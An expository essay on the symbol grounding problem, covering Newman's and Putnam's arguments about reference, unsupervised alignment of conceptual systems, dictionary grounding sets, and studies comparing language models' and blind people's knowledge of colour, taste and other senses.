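Relations alone cannot fix what words refer to if we may interpret the relations however we like. Newman's (1928) *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* gives the reason, in reply to Bertrand Russell's view that we can know nothing about the unperceived world except its structure. Two systems have the same structure if you can pair off their members so that two members of one stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the other's. Newman's example is a group of people and a sheet of paper with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The people and the dots have the same structure, though they are otherwise nothing alike.

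Newman's objection was that any collection has any structure you like, as long as it has the right number of members. To see why, lay five spoons on a table and let each stand for one node of the fire and ice graph. Then define a relation HasProperty* that holds between the "fire" spoon and the "hot" spoon, between the "ice" spoon and the "cold" spoon, and between no others. Do the same for the remaining labels. In general, if $f$ gives each node an object of its own, let

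$$R^*=\{(f(x),f(y)) : (x,R,y)\text{ is in the graph}\}.$$

Every edge is then true of the spoons, by construction. The same method makes all of ConceptNet true of 8 million grains of sand. So if we claim only that some things and some relations fit the graph, we are claiming only that there are enough things. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains why this was awkward for Russell. If his view were right, observing the world could tell us only how many things it contains.

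Hilary Putnam made a related point about language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Putnam left "on" with its ordinary meaning and gave new meanings to the nouns in "A cat is on a mat". What the new words, cat* and mat*, apply to depends on how things are:

| Situation | cat* applies to | mat* applies to | "A cat* is on a mat*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
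| a cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| no cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

The new sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the old one. But the actual world has cats on mats and cherries on trees, so cat* refers to cherries. Putnam argued that one can reinterpret a whole language this way, so even a complete account of when each sentence is true wouldn't settle what its words refer to. Nobody thinks "cat" might mean cherries, so something rules it out, but Putnam's point was that the truth of the sentences can't. Even if ConceptNet's users had voted correctly on every edge, their votes would therefore not have ruled out "cat" referring to cherries.

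### Restricting the relations

One could object that HasProperty* shouldn't count, since it is just a list of pairs drawn up to make the edges true. Newman called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he argued that real relations are nearly as easy to find. If the objects are named $a$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, for instance, the relation "named with letters of different alphabets" connects $a$ with each of the others. This relation is silly, but it is more than a list of pairs. To exclude it, we would have to allow only important relations, and Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only where they hold.

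He concluded that Russell needed at least one relation that we know directly, such as events being next to each other in space and time. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* defends a similar solution, taking relations "in intension", which means identifying a relation by what it is and not by the pairs it connects.

For a commonsense graph, this means fixing what the relation labels mean. If HasProperty has to mean having a property and MadeOf has to mean consisting of something, the spoons are ruled out immediately, because no spoon is a property of another spoon. Whether anything fits the graph then depends on what the world is like. Each new edge excludes more alternatives, though ruling out coal and snow might take a great many edges. Fixing the meanings of just the 36 core relations in ConceptNet would go a long way towards fixing what millions of terms refer to.

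Fixing the meaning of a relation label limits what the words it links can refer to, but how much depends on the label. Fixing the meaning of RelatedTo, the most common label, rules out hardly any interpretations, because almost any two things are related in some way.

The relation labels also need meanings. If a program knows R7 only by the rules for handling it, the same problem returns. Putnam raised this objection to philosophers who say that causal links fix reference. He argued that if "cause" is one more word in the theory, we can reinterpret it along with the rest. They usually answer that the causal links themselves fix reference, whether or not anyone has a theory of them. That seems right, but it means that relations between words alone are not enough. Somebody has to know what HasProperty means in a way that does not consist of more edges in the graph.

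### Matching two systems without shared names

Cyc's builders thought that a large enough knowledge base would settle what its terms refer to. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, quote Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's 1991 claim that one could rename everything in Cyc G001, G002 and so on and still reconstruct the original names, and that this gets easier as the knowledge base grows. But Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed to reconstruct the names "using our knowledge of the world". Anyone who did this would be comparing Cyc with another system, their own knowledge, whose concepts already have referents.

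This kind of comparison is something one can test. Goldstone and Rogosky wrote a program, ABSURDIST, to answer Fodor's objection that one can't compare two people's concepts without first knowing which of them are the same. Its only input is two tables, each listing how far apart the concepts in one system are. It keeps a number between 0 and 1 for every possible pairing of a concept $q$ in system A with a concept $x$ in system B, starting at about 0.5. Support for a pairing comes from

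$$R(q,x)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r\neq q}\,\sum_{y\neq x}e^{-|D(q,r)-D(x,y)|}\;C(r,y),$$

where $n$ is the number of concepts in each system, $D$ is distance within a system and $C(r,y)$ is the current strength of the pairing of $r$ with $y$. If $q$ is as far from $r$ as $x$ is from $y$, and $r$ already looks like $y$, then $q$ starts to look like $x$. Rival pairings of the same concept weaken each other.

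Goldstone and Rogosky placed points representing concepts at random on a plane, copied them, shifted each copied point slightly, and ran the program 1,000 times for each setting. With shifts of 0.3%, it paired every point correctly in less than half of the runs with three points, 74% with five and 92% with fifteen. Random pairing would get all fifteen right less than once in a trillion tries. Adding points helped because each point then had more distances to distinguish it from the others.

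The program could even tell apart two points in a five-point system that had the same four distances to the other points, because those distances were to different points. Fire and ice are harder to tell apart, because everything related to them swaps too.

The method was fragile, however. With shifts of 0.6%, the success rate for fifteen points fell from 92% to 17%, and two people's concepts surely differ by more than that. A little outside help improved the results. At this noise level, the program got 31% of the individual pairings right for fifteen points. Giving it one correct pairing in advance could have raised this to at most 35.6% if only that pairing had benefited, but the actual gain was far bigger. Goldstone and Rogosky conclude that relations between concepts strengthen links to the world, and vice versa. They also say that matching two systems doesn't show what the concepts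 in either of them mean.

### Words, pictures and sounds

ABSURDIST's systems matched because one was a copy of the other. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, used real data to study whether text and perception share enough structure to be matched. They made one set of vectors from words that occur together in text, another from objects that occur together in about 9 million photographs, and a third from sounds that occur together in about 2 million ten-second clips. They then scored a proposed matching, such as words to pictures, by how well the similarities among the words agreed with those among the matched pictures.

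A useful score should go up as a matching gets more accurate. Roads and Love checked this for words and pictures by sampling up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy. The correlation between score and accuracy was .16 for 10 concepts, .67 for 30, .96 for 100 and .98 for 300. As they point out, with only two concepts there would be nothing to tell them apart. Worse mistakes also lowered the score more. Confusing two fruits lowered it by 0.16% on average, while confusing concepts across the categories of fruit, musical instrument and bird lowered it by 1.31%. Ten concepts were easier to match when sounds were added to words and pictures, or when the concepts were ones that children learn early.

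There are two reasons for caution. People and programs had labelled the objects in the photographs, so human categories were built into the picture system, although vectors made directly from pixels still matched fairly well. Some wrong matchings also scored higher than the right one. Roads and Love showed that the information needed for matching is there, but left open how a learner would find the best matching among the about $10^{614}$ possible for 300 concepts.

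Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, did search for it. They took neural networks trained on images and others trained on text, and looked for the matching $\pi$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i<j}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)^2$$

Here $D$ holds the distances between concepts in one system and $D'$ those in the other. Suppose that in text "cat" and "dog" are 1 apart, "cat" and "airplane" 5, and "dog" and "airplane" 4. Among the pictures, A and B are 1.2 apart, A and C 4.1, and B and C 5. Matching A with the dog, B with the cat and C with the airplane gives 0.04 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.05. Swapping the cat and the dog gives 1.85, and the other four matchings give larger totals. But if cats and dogs were equally far from airplanes, the two best matchings would tie, as in the fire and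 ice problem. Schnaus and colleagues name symmetry as one obstacle to matching.

With ten classes of object, most pairs of models did better than the 10% expected by chance. The best image model got 80% right on one collection of pictures and 100% on another. Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew, even though Schnaus and colleagues had used the true pairing to pick the classes easiest to match. Their program also slows quickly as classes are added, and could guarantee the best solution only up to about 40. They doubt that a concept like "freedom of speech", which has no obvious look, could ever be matched to pictures without help.

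### Ninety-three colours

Colours give the most striking match so far. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) used similarity ratings for pairs drawn from 93 colours, made by 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, then used a program to match each set to the typical group's ratings without giving it the correct pairing of colours. They included two standard formulas for the distance between colours, RGB and LAB, as baselines. The ordinary correlation in the middle column assumes the correct pairing.

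| Matched with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | .71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | .62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | .60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | .57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would get 1.1%. The LAB formula has nearly as high a correlation as GPT-4 but almost no correct matches, so a method can correlate well overall and still fail to tell neighbouring shades apart.

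However, Kawakita and colleagues identified each colour for GPT-4 by its hex code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue light in it. The code already ties each item to a physical colour, so the experiment shows that GPT-4 knows how colours look to people relative to one another, but it does not show that those relations gave GPT-4's terms their referents.

The last row is a problem for Søgaard's view that matching structure fixes what colour words refer to. Colour-blind people's ratings matched those of other people for only seven of 93 colours. If matching structure fixed reference, their word "red" should usually refer to some other colour. Most of us would say that it refers to red and that they are sometimes wrong about what is red. The fact that they learned the word from everybody else explains this more easily than matching structure does.

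### What a match proves

Much of the newer work concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture that neural networks come to share one statistical model of reality as they grow. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a version of it for one family of training methods. If images and text depict the same world, and training pairs up inputs that relate the same states of that world, then the two models learn the same vectors apart from a rotation. The paper also cites earlier work that found such a rotation between the word vectors of two languages without any translated pairs, and used it to translate. The theorem explains why matching without such pairs can work, but it assumes that both systems depict the same world, which is what a sceptic about reference wants explained.

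The match between words and images is still loose. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, find that separately trained image and text models can agree more closely than models trained to agree, but much less closely than two image models or two text models do. They also caution that a network's depth and width affect the usual measures of similarity, so a high score means little without a baseline.

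Even a perfect match between two systems of relations wouldn't establish reference. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out that "dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English ("serpent", "monster") as in Portuguese ("serpente", "monstro"), even though dragons don't exist. The similarity comes from the people who tell stories about dragons. Ramidi and Scharp suspect that some of the agreement between other systems also reflects how humans live and perceive on Earth.

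Aho and colleagues tested how much a few known word-image pairs help a program match new words to images. The program was given the correct image for each of a small set of words, then had to pair two new words with two new images by their similarity to the known ones. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known words, and about 90% with 83. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### How few words a dictionary needs

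Harnad's learner, stuck with a dictionary in an unknown language, raises the question of how many words they would have to know already. Harnad and several colleagues worked out an answer for real dictionaries. They treat a dictionary as a directed graph, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define, and ignore function words like "not", "when" and "in". A made-up dictionary of five words shows the method:

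| Word | Definition | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| hot | not cold | cold |
| cold | not hot | hot |
| ice | water when cold | water, cold |
| water | ice when not cold | ice, cold |
| slush | ice in water | ice, water |

The first step is to remove every word that no definition uses, and to repeat this until every remaining word is used in a definition. Here this removes only "slush". The remaining four words are the kernel, and anyone who knows them can learn the rest. In a bigger example from *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), the first round removes "apple", "banana" and "tomato", after which "color" and "eatable" can be removed too.

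Knowing part of the kernel is enough to learn the rest of the dictionary. If you know "hot" and "water", you can look up "cold", then "ice", then "slush". If you know only "hot" and "cold", you can't learn any more words, because the definition of "ice" uses "water" and the definition of "water" uses "ice". A grounding set is a set of words from which you can learn all the others, and a set qualifies exactly when it includes at least one word from every loop. This dictionary has two separate loops, hot–cold and ice–water, so its smallest grounding sets have two words each, and there are four such sets.

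Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, did this for four English dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | 1,396 |

About one word in 70 is enough to define the rest. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners, and their publishers meant to define every word using a list of 2,000 basic words. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that neither dictionary kept strictly to its list, but that a much shorter list would have been enough. Finding the smallest possible set is an extremely hard computing problem, and for the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing found only sets close to the smallest.

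Most of each kernel is a core of words that all lead to one another through their definitions, like "hot" and "cold" in the example. Small groups of words, like "ice" and "water", surround the core and depend on it. People tend to use core words often and learn them young, while the words in the surrounding groups are more concrete. Every smallest grounding set contains words of both kinds.

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues simplified their counts by using only the first meaning of each word and treating a definition as an unordered collection of words. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) identifies the difficulty behind the first simplification, which is how a program should decide which meaning of a defining word is intended. The counts also ignore function words, which matters more than it seems to, because a learner who gets from "hot" to "cold"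 has to understand "not". Understanding "not" is the counterpart of knowing what HasProperty means, and without it Newman's argument would apply to the dictionary too.

### Definitions and edges

This does not show that about a thousand anchors would ground ConceptNet as well, because the method relies on a definition being enough to learn a word from, at least roughly, once you know the words in it. ConceptNet's edges are not guaranteed to be enough. Suppose you know "fruit" and "sour", and you find (lemon, IsA, fruit) and (lemon, HasProperty, sour). Both facts are equally true of limes. Each edge gives one fact about lemons, and nothing marks the point at which the facts add up to a description that fits only lemons.

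A few edges use the relation DefinedAs, which links "peace" to "absence of war", for example. But "absence of war" is a single node, like "catching fish", so the meanings of "absence" and "war" don't help a program that can't combine them.

Anchors can still help a lot when a reader already knows about the world and only needs to match codes to concepts. A handful of known terms and the meanings of the labels might be enough for that reader to identify most of the well-connected part of the graph, much as one known pairing helped ABSURDIST. A learner who has never come across lemons has to learn the concept from the edges, and for many terms the edges don't contain it. If a rare word's only edge is a RelatedTo link to "plant", the learner could know every other term in ConceptNet and still not know which plant the word refers to, or whether it refers to a plant at all.

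## What can be learned about the senses without perception

A learner who has never come across a lemon might still find the edges (lemon, HasProperty, sour) and (lemon, HasProperty, yellow) in a graph like ConceptNet. Both are correct, but they leave out most of what a person notices on biting into a lemon. They don't show that a lemon is sourer than an orange, and "yellow" also covers butter, egg yolks and school buses, which are not the same colour. The edges also omit the smell of the peel, the sting of the juice in a cut and the grip needed to squeeze half a lemon.

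There are three things one might know about the sourness of lemons:

- the fact that lemons are sour;
- how sour they are compared with other things, so that one would rank them above oranges, and oranges above bananas;
- how to recognise sourness in something one is tasting.

Someone who has lost the sense of taste still knows that lemons are sour and how foods rank by sourness, but can't tell lemonade from sugar water by sipping it. An edge in a knowledge graph stores the fact that lemons are sour, but no amount of text lets a program taste anything. Whether a program can learn the ranking from text is an open question. It might be able to, because people constantly compare things in writing.

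### Rating 4,442 words

The largest comparison of this kind is by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked language models to rate words that people had already rated in two existing collections. In one, 829 people in Glasgow rated words on nine general features. Xu and colleagues used seven of these, including how pleasant a word's meaning is, how exciting, how large and how easy to picture. In the other, 3,500 people recruited online rated how much they experience something through each of six senses (the usual five, plus sensations inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hands or the mouth. For example, they rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling. The two collections share 4,442 words.

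The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, in versions from 2023 or soon after. At first the OpenAI models kept answering that they had no body and so could not experience the words. Xu and colleagues changed the question to how much humans experience them, so the ratings are estimates of what people would say.

The models' ratings correlated with people's above .50 on most of the general features, and GPT-4 reached .93 for pleasantness. Agreement was weaker on the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as closely as two people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

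| Model | Training data, according to Xu and colleagues | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On pleasantness and excitement, all four models' ratings matched individual people's ratings better than people's ratings matched one another's. A model's rating is something like an average of many people's views, and an average is usually closer to each person's view than another person's view is.

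A word's ratings also matter in combination. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are included. Xu and colleagues therefore treated each word's ratings as a short vector and compared how the models and people arranged the words. For the two OpenAI models, agreement was only about .02 lower on the senses than on the general features, but about .21 lower on movement. For the two Google models, agreement on both was more than .20 lower. The steady fall from general features to senses to movement, which the paper emphasises, is therefore clear for only one company's models.

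Movement may be hard to learn from text because people seldom describe details such as how the fingers close around a lemon. The same reporting bias leaves such facts out of ConceptNet. Xu and colleagues also suggest that people's understanding of actions depends more on having performed them. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) reports taste ratings for "lemon" on a scale that runs up to 5. People gave it 4.45, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it 4.49, and Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, gave it 0.01. Gemma could almost certainly have completed the sentence "Lemons taste ..." correctly, but it could not turn that fact into a sensible rating.

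Some of the models' poor results may therefore reflect trouble with the task. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes an experiment in which further training on some of the human ratings made models substantially better at producing the rest. The models gained no senses from this training, but they did learn from the ratings of people who have them. Training COMET on a graph may similarly have helped it express knowledge it already had.

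The ratings are also a coarse test of perceptual knowledge. A high taste score for lemons means that people experience them largely by tasting them. Honey should score high too, so a model could match every rating and still rank honey as more sour than lemons.

### What training on images changed

GPT-4 and Gemini did better than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, and Xu and colleagues looked for signs that images were the reason. If they were, the improvement should be greatest on features connected with sight. The researchers measured each feature's connection with sight by correlating human ratings. Ratings of how easy a word is to picture correlated at .69 with ratings of how much people experience the thing by seeing it, while taste ratings correlated with those same sight ratings at .01.

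GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 grew with a feature's connection to sight, which accounted for 70% of the variation in the advantage. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. Results for touch improved too, perhaps because people can see whether something is rough or soft. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from one sense can spread to related ones.

The comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on two pairs of models that differ in more than their training on images, and the companies publish little about how they made them. Xu and colleagues call it a pilot analysis. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that works only with text, performed about as well as GPT-4, which is hard to explain if training on images is the main cause. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, models that could process images did no better than the others even on ratings for sight.

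GPT-4 may not belong in the column for images. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, used a version released at about the same time and describe it as trained only on text.

*Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) used a different kind of test, comparing models trained on pictures with models trained on text by how well a simple program could predict an object's attributes from their vectors. The models trained on pictures generally beat fixed word vectors and, to some extent, language models. They did so for colour, as expected, but also for what objects are used for and for encyclopedic facts, which ought to be easier to learn from text. They also did well on taste. The attributes "tastes good" and "tastes sweet" apply only to food, which a model can recognise from a photograph. The program can therefore predict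 taste from the kind of object, much as someone who has never tried a lychee can guess that it is sweet because it is a fruit.

### Colours, notes and smells in text

Xu and colleagues asked how strongly each word involves a sense. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether text preserves how perceptions within a sense relate to each other, such as which colours look alike. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, they tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text.

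One study used 330 colour samples that 51 people had named, and kept the 18 most common names. It placed each name in colour space at the average of the samples people had given that name, measured on the LAB scale, which is meant to make distances match how different colours look. It then averaged each language model's vectors for a name over simple sentences like "the skirt is red", and checked whether names with similar vectors stood for similar colours.

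The models' representations of colour names matched how people perceive colours, but only roughly. When the names appeared in sentences, the rank correlation was at most .26 for BERT and .25 for ELECTRA. Shuffling the colours removed the match, so it was real. But fixed word vectors reached .23 on the same measure, and simple counts of neighbouring words, much like those behind ConceptNet's graph-only vectors, reached .17. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Names that often occur in set phrases matched worse, presumably because a phrase like "red tape" carries no information about what red looks like.

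Later models have done far better. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar pairs of colours, notes, tastes and other sensations are, and compared the answers with people's. The table gives their result for each sense. The last column shows how well people agreed with each other, which the researchers measured only for the two sets of ratings they collected themselves.

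| Sensation | Model | Correlation with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | .92 | .95 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | .89 | not measured |
| Colour | GPT-4 | .84 | not measured |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | .57 | .63 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | .54 | not measured |
| Timbre (the character of a sound) | GPT-3.5 | .42 | not measured |

These correlations are of a different type from Abdou and colleagues', so their sizes aren't directly comparable. But GPT-4's answers produced the familiar colour wheel. For pitch, the GPT models reproduced a subtler effect, Western listeners' tendency to hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than two notes slightly closer together.

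The prompts described each note by its frequency and each colour by its hex code, and a program could calculate similarity from those numbers. To test whether GPT-4 relied on such a calculation, Marjieh and colleagues replaced the colour codes with ordinary colour names, and the correlation fell only from .84 to .79. It was .53 when they gave GPT-4 only words that people associate with a colour, and .77, no better than with the names, when they showed it the colours as pictures.

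GPT-4 improved on the older models by .15 for colour, but it also improved by .16 for both pitch and taste, which photographs don't show. Marjieh and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from more or better text, which is another reason to doubt that images explain Xu and colleagues' result.

GPT-4's colour naming did not quite match people's. In English, it used "turquoise" as the main name for 46 of 330 samples, while people used it for 15. In Russian, however, it distinguished light blue from dark blue, which have separate basic names in that language.

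Marjieh and colleagues treat such results as a lower bound on what language contains about perception, since a better learner might extract more. Results on smell suggest that they are right. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on which descriptions fit various smells, with the questions translated into 21 languages. The score was the chance of ranking a description that fits above one that doesn't, so guessing would give .50. Pooling one model's answers across all the languages gave .828, and pooling all seven models as well gave .896. Different languages and models evidently contain partly different information about smell.

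### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke thought that someone born blind could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but would never understand what yellow is. People born blind are the closest human comparison to a model trained on text, at least for colour, which can be perceived only by sight.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, on a scale from 0 (no two people used the same word) to 1 (everyone used the same word).

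| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | .81 | .11 |
| Skin texture | .77 | .17 |
| Colour | .35 | .47 |

Blind participants knew less about animals' colour than about any other feature of their appearance, although colour is the easiest to describe. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people say. Kim and colleagues conclude that they mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Blind participants correctly grouped bats with mammals for texture and with birds for shape. Such inferences fail for colour, since swans and crows are both birds but have different colours. When sorting animals by colour, blind participants partly followed biological relatedness, while sighted participants did not.

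Another possible reason for the result on colour is that sighted speakers may not mention a feature, even one that is easy to describe, because they assume that everybody can see it. Blind people would then have had little to remember.

Some of blind people's knowledge was also less detailed. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted people both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only sighted people ranked bears above cows.

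Blind people understand how colour works much better than they know the colours of particular things. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports a later study by Kim and colleagues in which only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas. But the blind participants agreed with sighted people that two strawberries or two stop signs probably share a colour, and that two books may well not. They made the same judgments about invented objects from an imaginary island. Marina Bedny, who led the research, says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people teaches this kind of understanding better than it teaches arbitrary facts about colour.

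ConceptNet can store an arbitrary fact like (banana, HasProperty, yellow), which half of the blind participants did not know. They did understand that makers give all stop signs one colour because the colour helps people notice them, but a single edge between two terms could not express that explanation.

Hauptman and colleagues tested this understanding by asking 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours various objects have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, one of which benefits from being colourful, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated at .59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with .72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated at .50 with both groups.

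Blind participants explained their answers by what the makers wanted, saying for example that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave similar reasons, but its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", a phrase it can only have picked up from people who had seen manuals.

GPT-4 can correctly state many facts that blind people tend to miss, such as that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink. It was trained on far more text than anyone could read, so it can rely on rarely stated facts where a person has to reason. Smaller models sometimes give "green" as the colour of a banana, because writers mostly mention a banana's colour when it is unusual. Hauptman and colleagues report that blind people don't make this mistake.

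Blind people even share some associations that seem to depend on seeing. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) note in *Learning about color from language* that many people born blind link red with heat and blue with cold, much as sighted people do. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people who lost their sight early also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though the effect was weaker than in sighted people.

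People born blind are an imperfect comparison for language models because they also learn by touching, hearing, tasting and moving. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* asked blind and sighted people to convey words by silent gesture. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to produce a gesture for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but the groups did not differ in this way for objects that people do handle. Both groups might mime peeling a banana, though sighted people more often went on to mime eating it or to outline its shape. A text-only model has no experience of handling objects, so blind people's success with colour doesn't show that a system with no senses could do equally well with everything.

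### Fact, ranking and recognition

For the colour of a lemon, these results come out as follows.

| | The fact that lemons are yellow | Ranking colours by likeness as people do | Recognising yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | can store it as an edge | nothing stored | no |
| Language model trained on text | yes | close to people's judgments in recent models | no |
| Adult born blind | about half know the equivalent fact for bananas | yes, at least that red is nearer to orange than to blue | no |
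| Language model that accepts pictures | yes | close to people's judgments | yes |
| Simple colour sensor | no | no | yes |

By 2024 a model could reproduce most of the layout of colours from colour names, although in 2021 it was reasonable to think that text preserved only a faint trace of it. Models have done less well on taste and movement, but the evidence doesn't show whether text lacks the information or the models of 2023 failed to extract it.

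Recognition is a different ability because it needs sensory input. GPT-4 could place lemon yellow correctly between other colours and still be unable to pick out a lemon without a picture.

### People learn words from words too

A defender of text-only models can reply that people learn most of their vocabulary from other words. Hardly anyone learns "mortgage", "photosynthesis" or "Jurassic" by encountering an example. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, accept that people can acquire concepts from language alone, and expect the balance between language and the senses to differ between concepts such as "cheese" and "democracy". Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, go further and ask whether language could be a key ingredient in creating human-like intelligence.

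The reply is right that people can learn a word without experiencing the thing it names. Kim and colleagues quote J. K. Rowling's description of an invented animal, the Clabbert, which looks like a cross between a monkey and a frog and has mottled green skin, webbed feet and short horns. Most readers could pick out a Clabbert in a drawing after reading that once, even though they learned the word entirely from other words.

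People can learn "Clabbert" from text because they have seen frogs, monkeys and green things. The description tells them how to combine experiences they already have, as Harnad's dictionary learner combines words that are already grounded. A model that has learned every word from text, including "green", has no such experiences to combine. People also need much less text. Xu and colleagues estimate that a person would need about 20,000 years to read the text used to train a model like GPT-3.

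Someone who has tasted vinegar but never a lemon can learn from the edge (lemon, HasProperty, sour) roughly what to expect from the first bite, and would notice if the lemon turned out to be sweet. A text-only model can use the same edge to infer that tea with lemon will need sugar, and to rank lemons near vinegar by sourness. But it can learn that a particular lemon is sweet only if someone writes that down.
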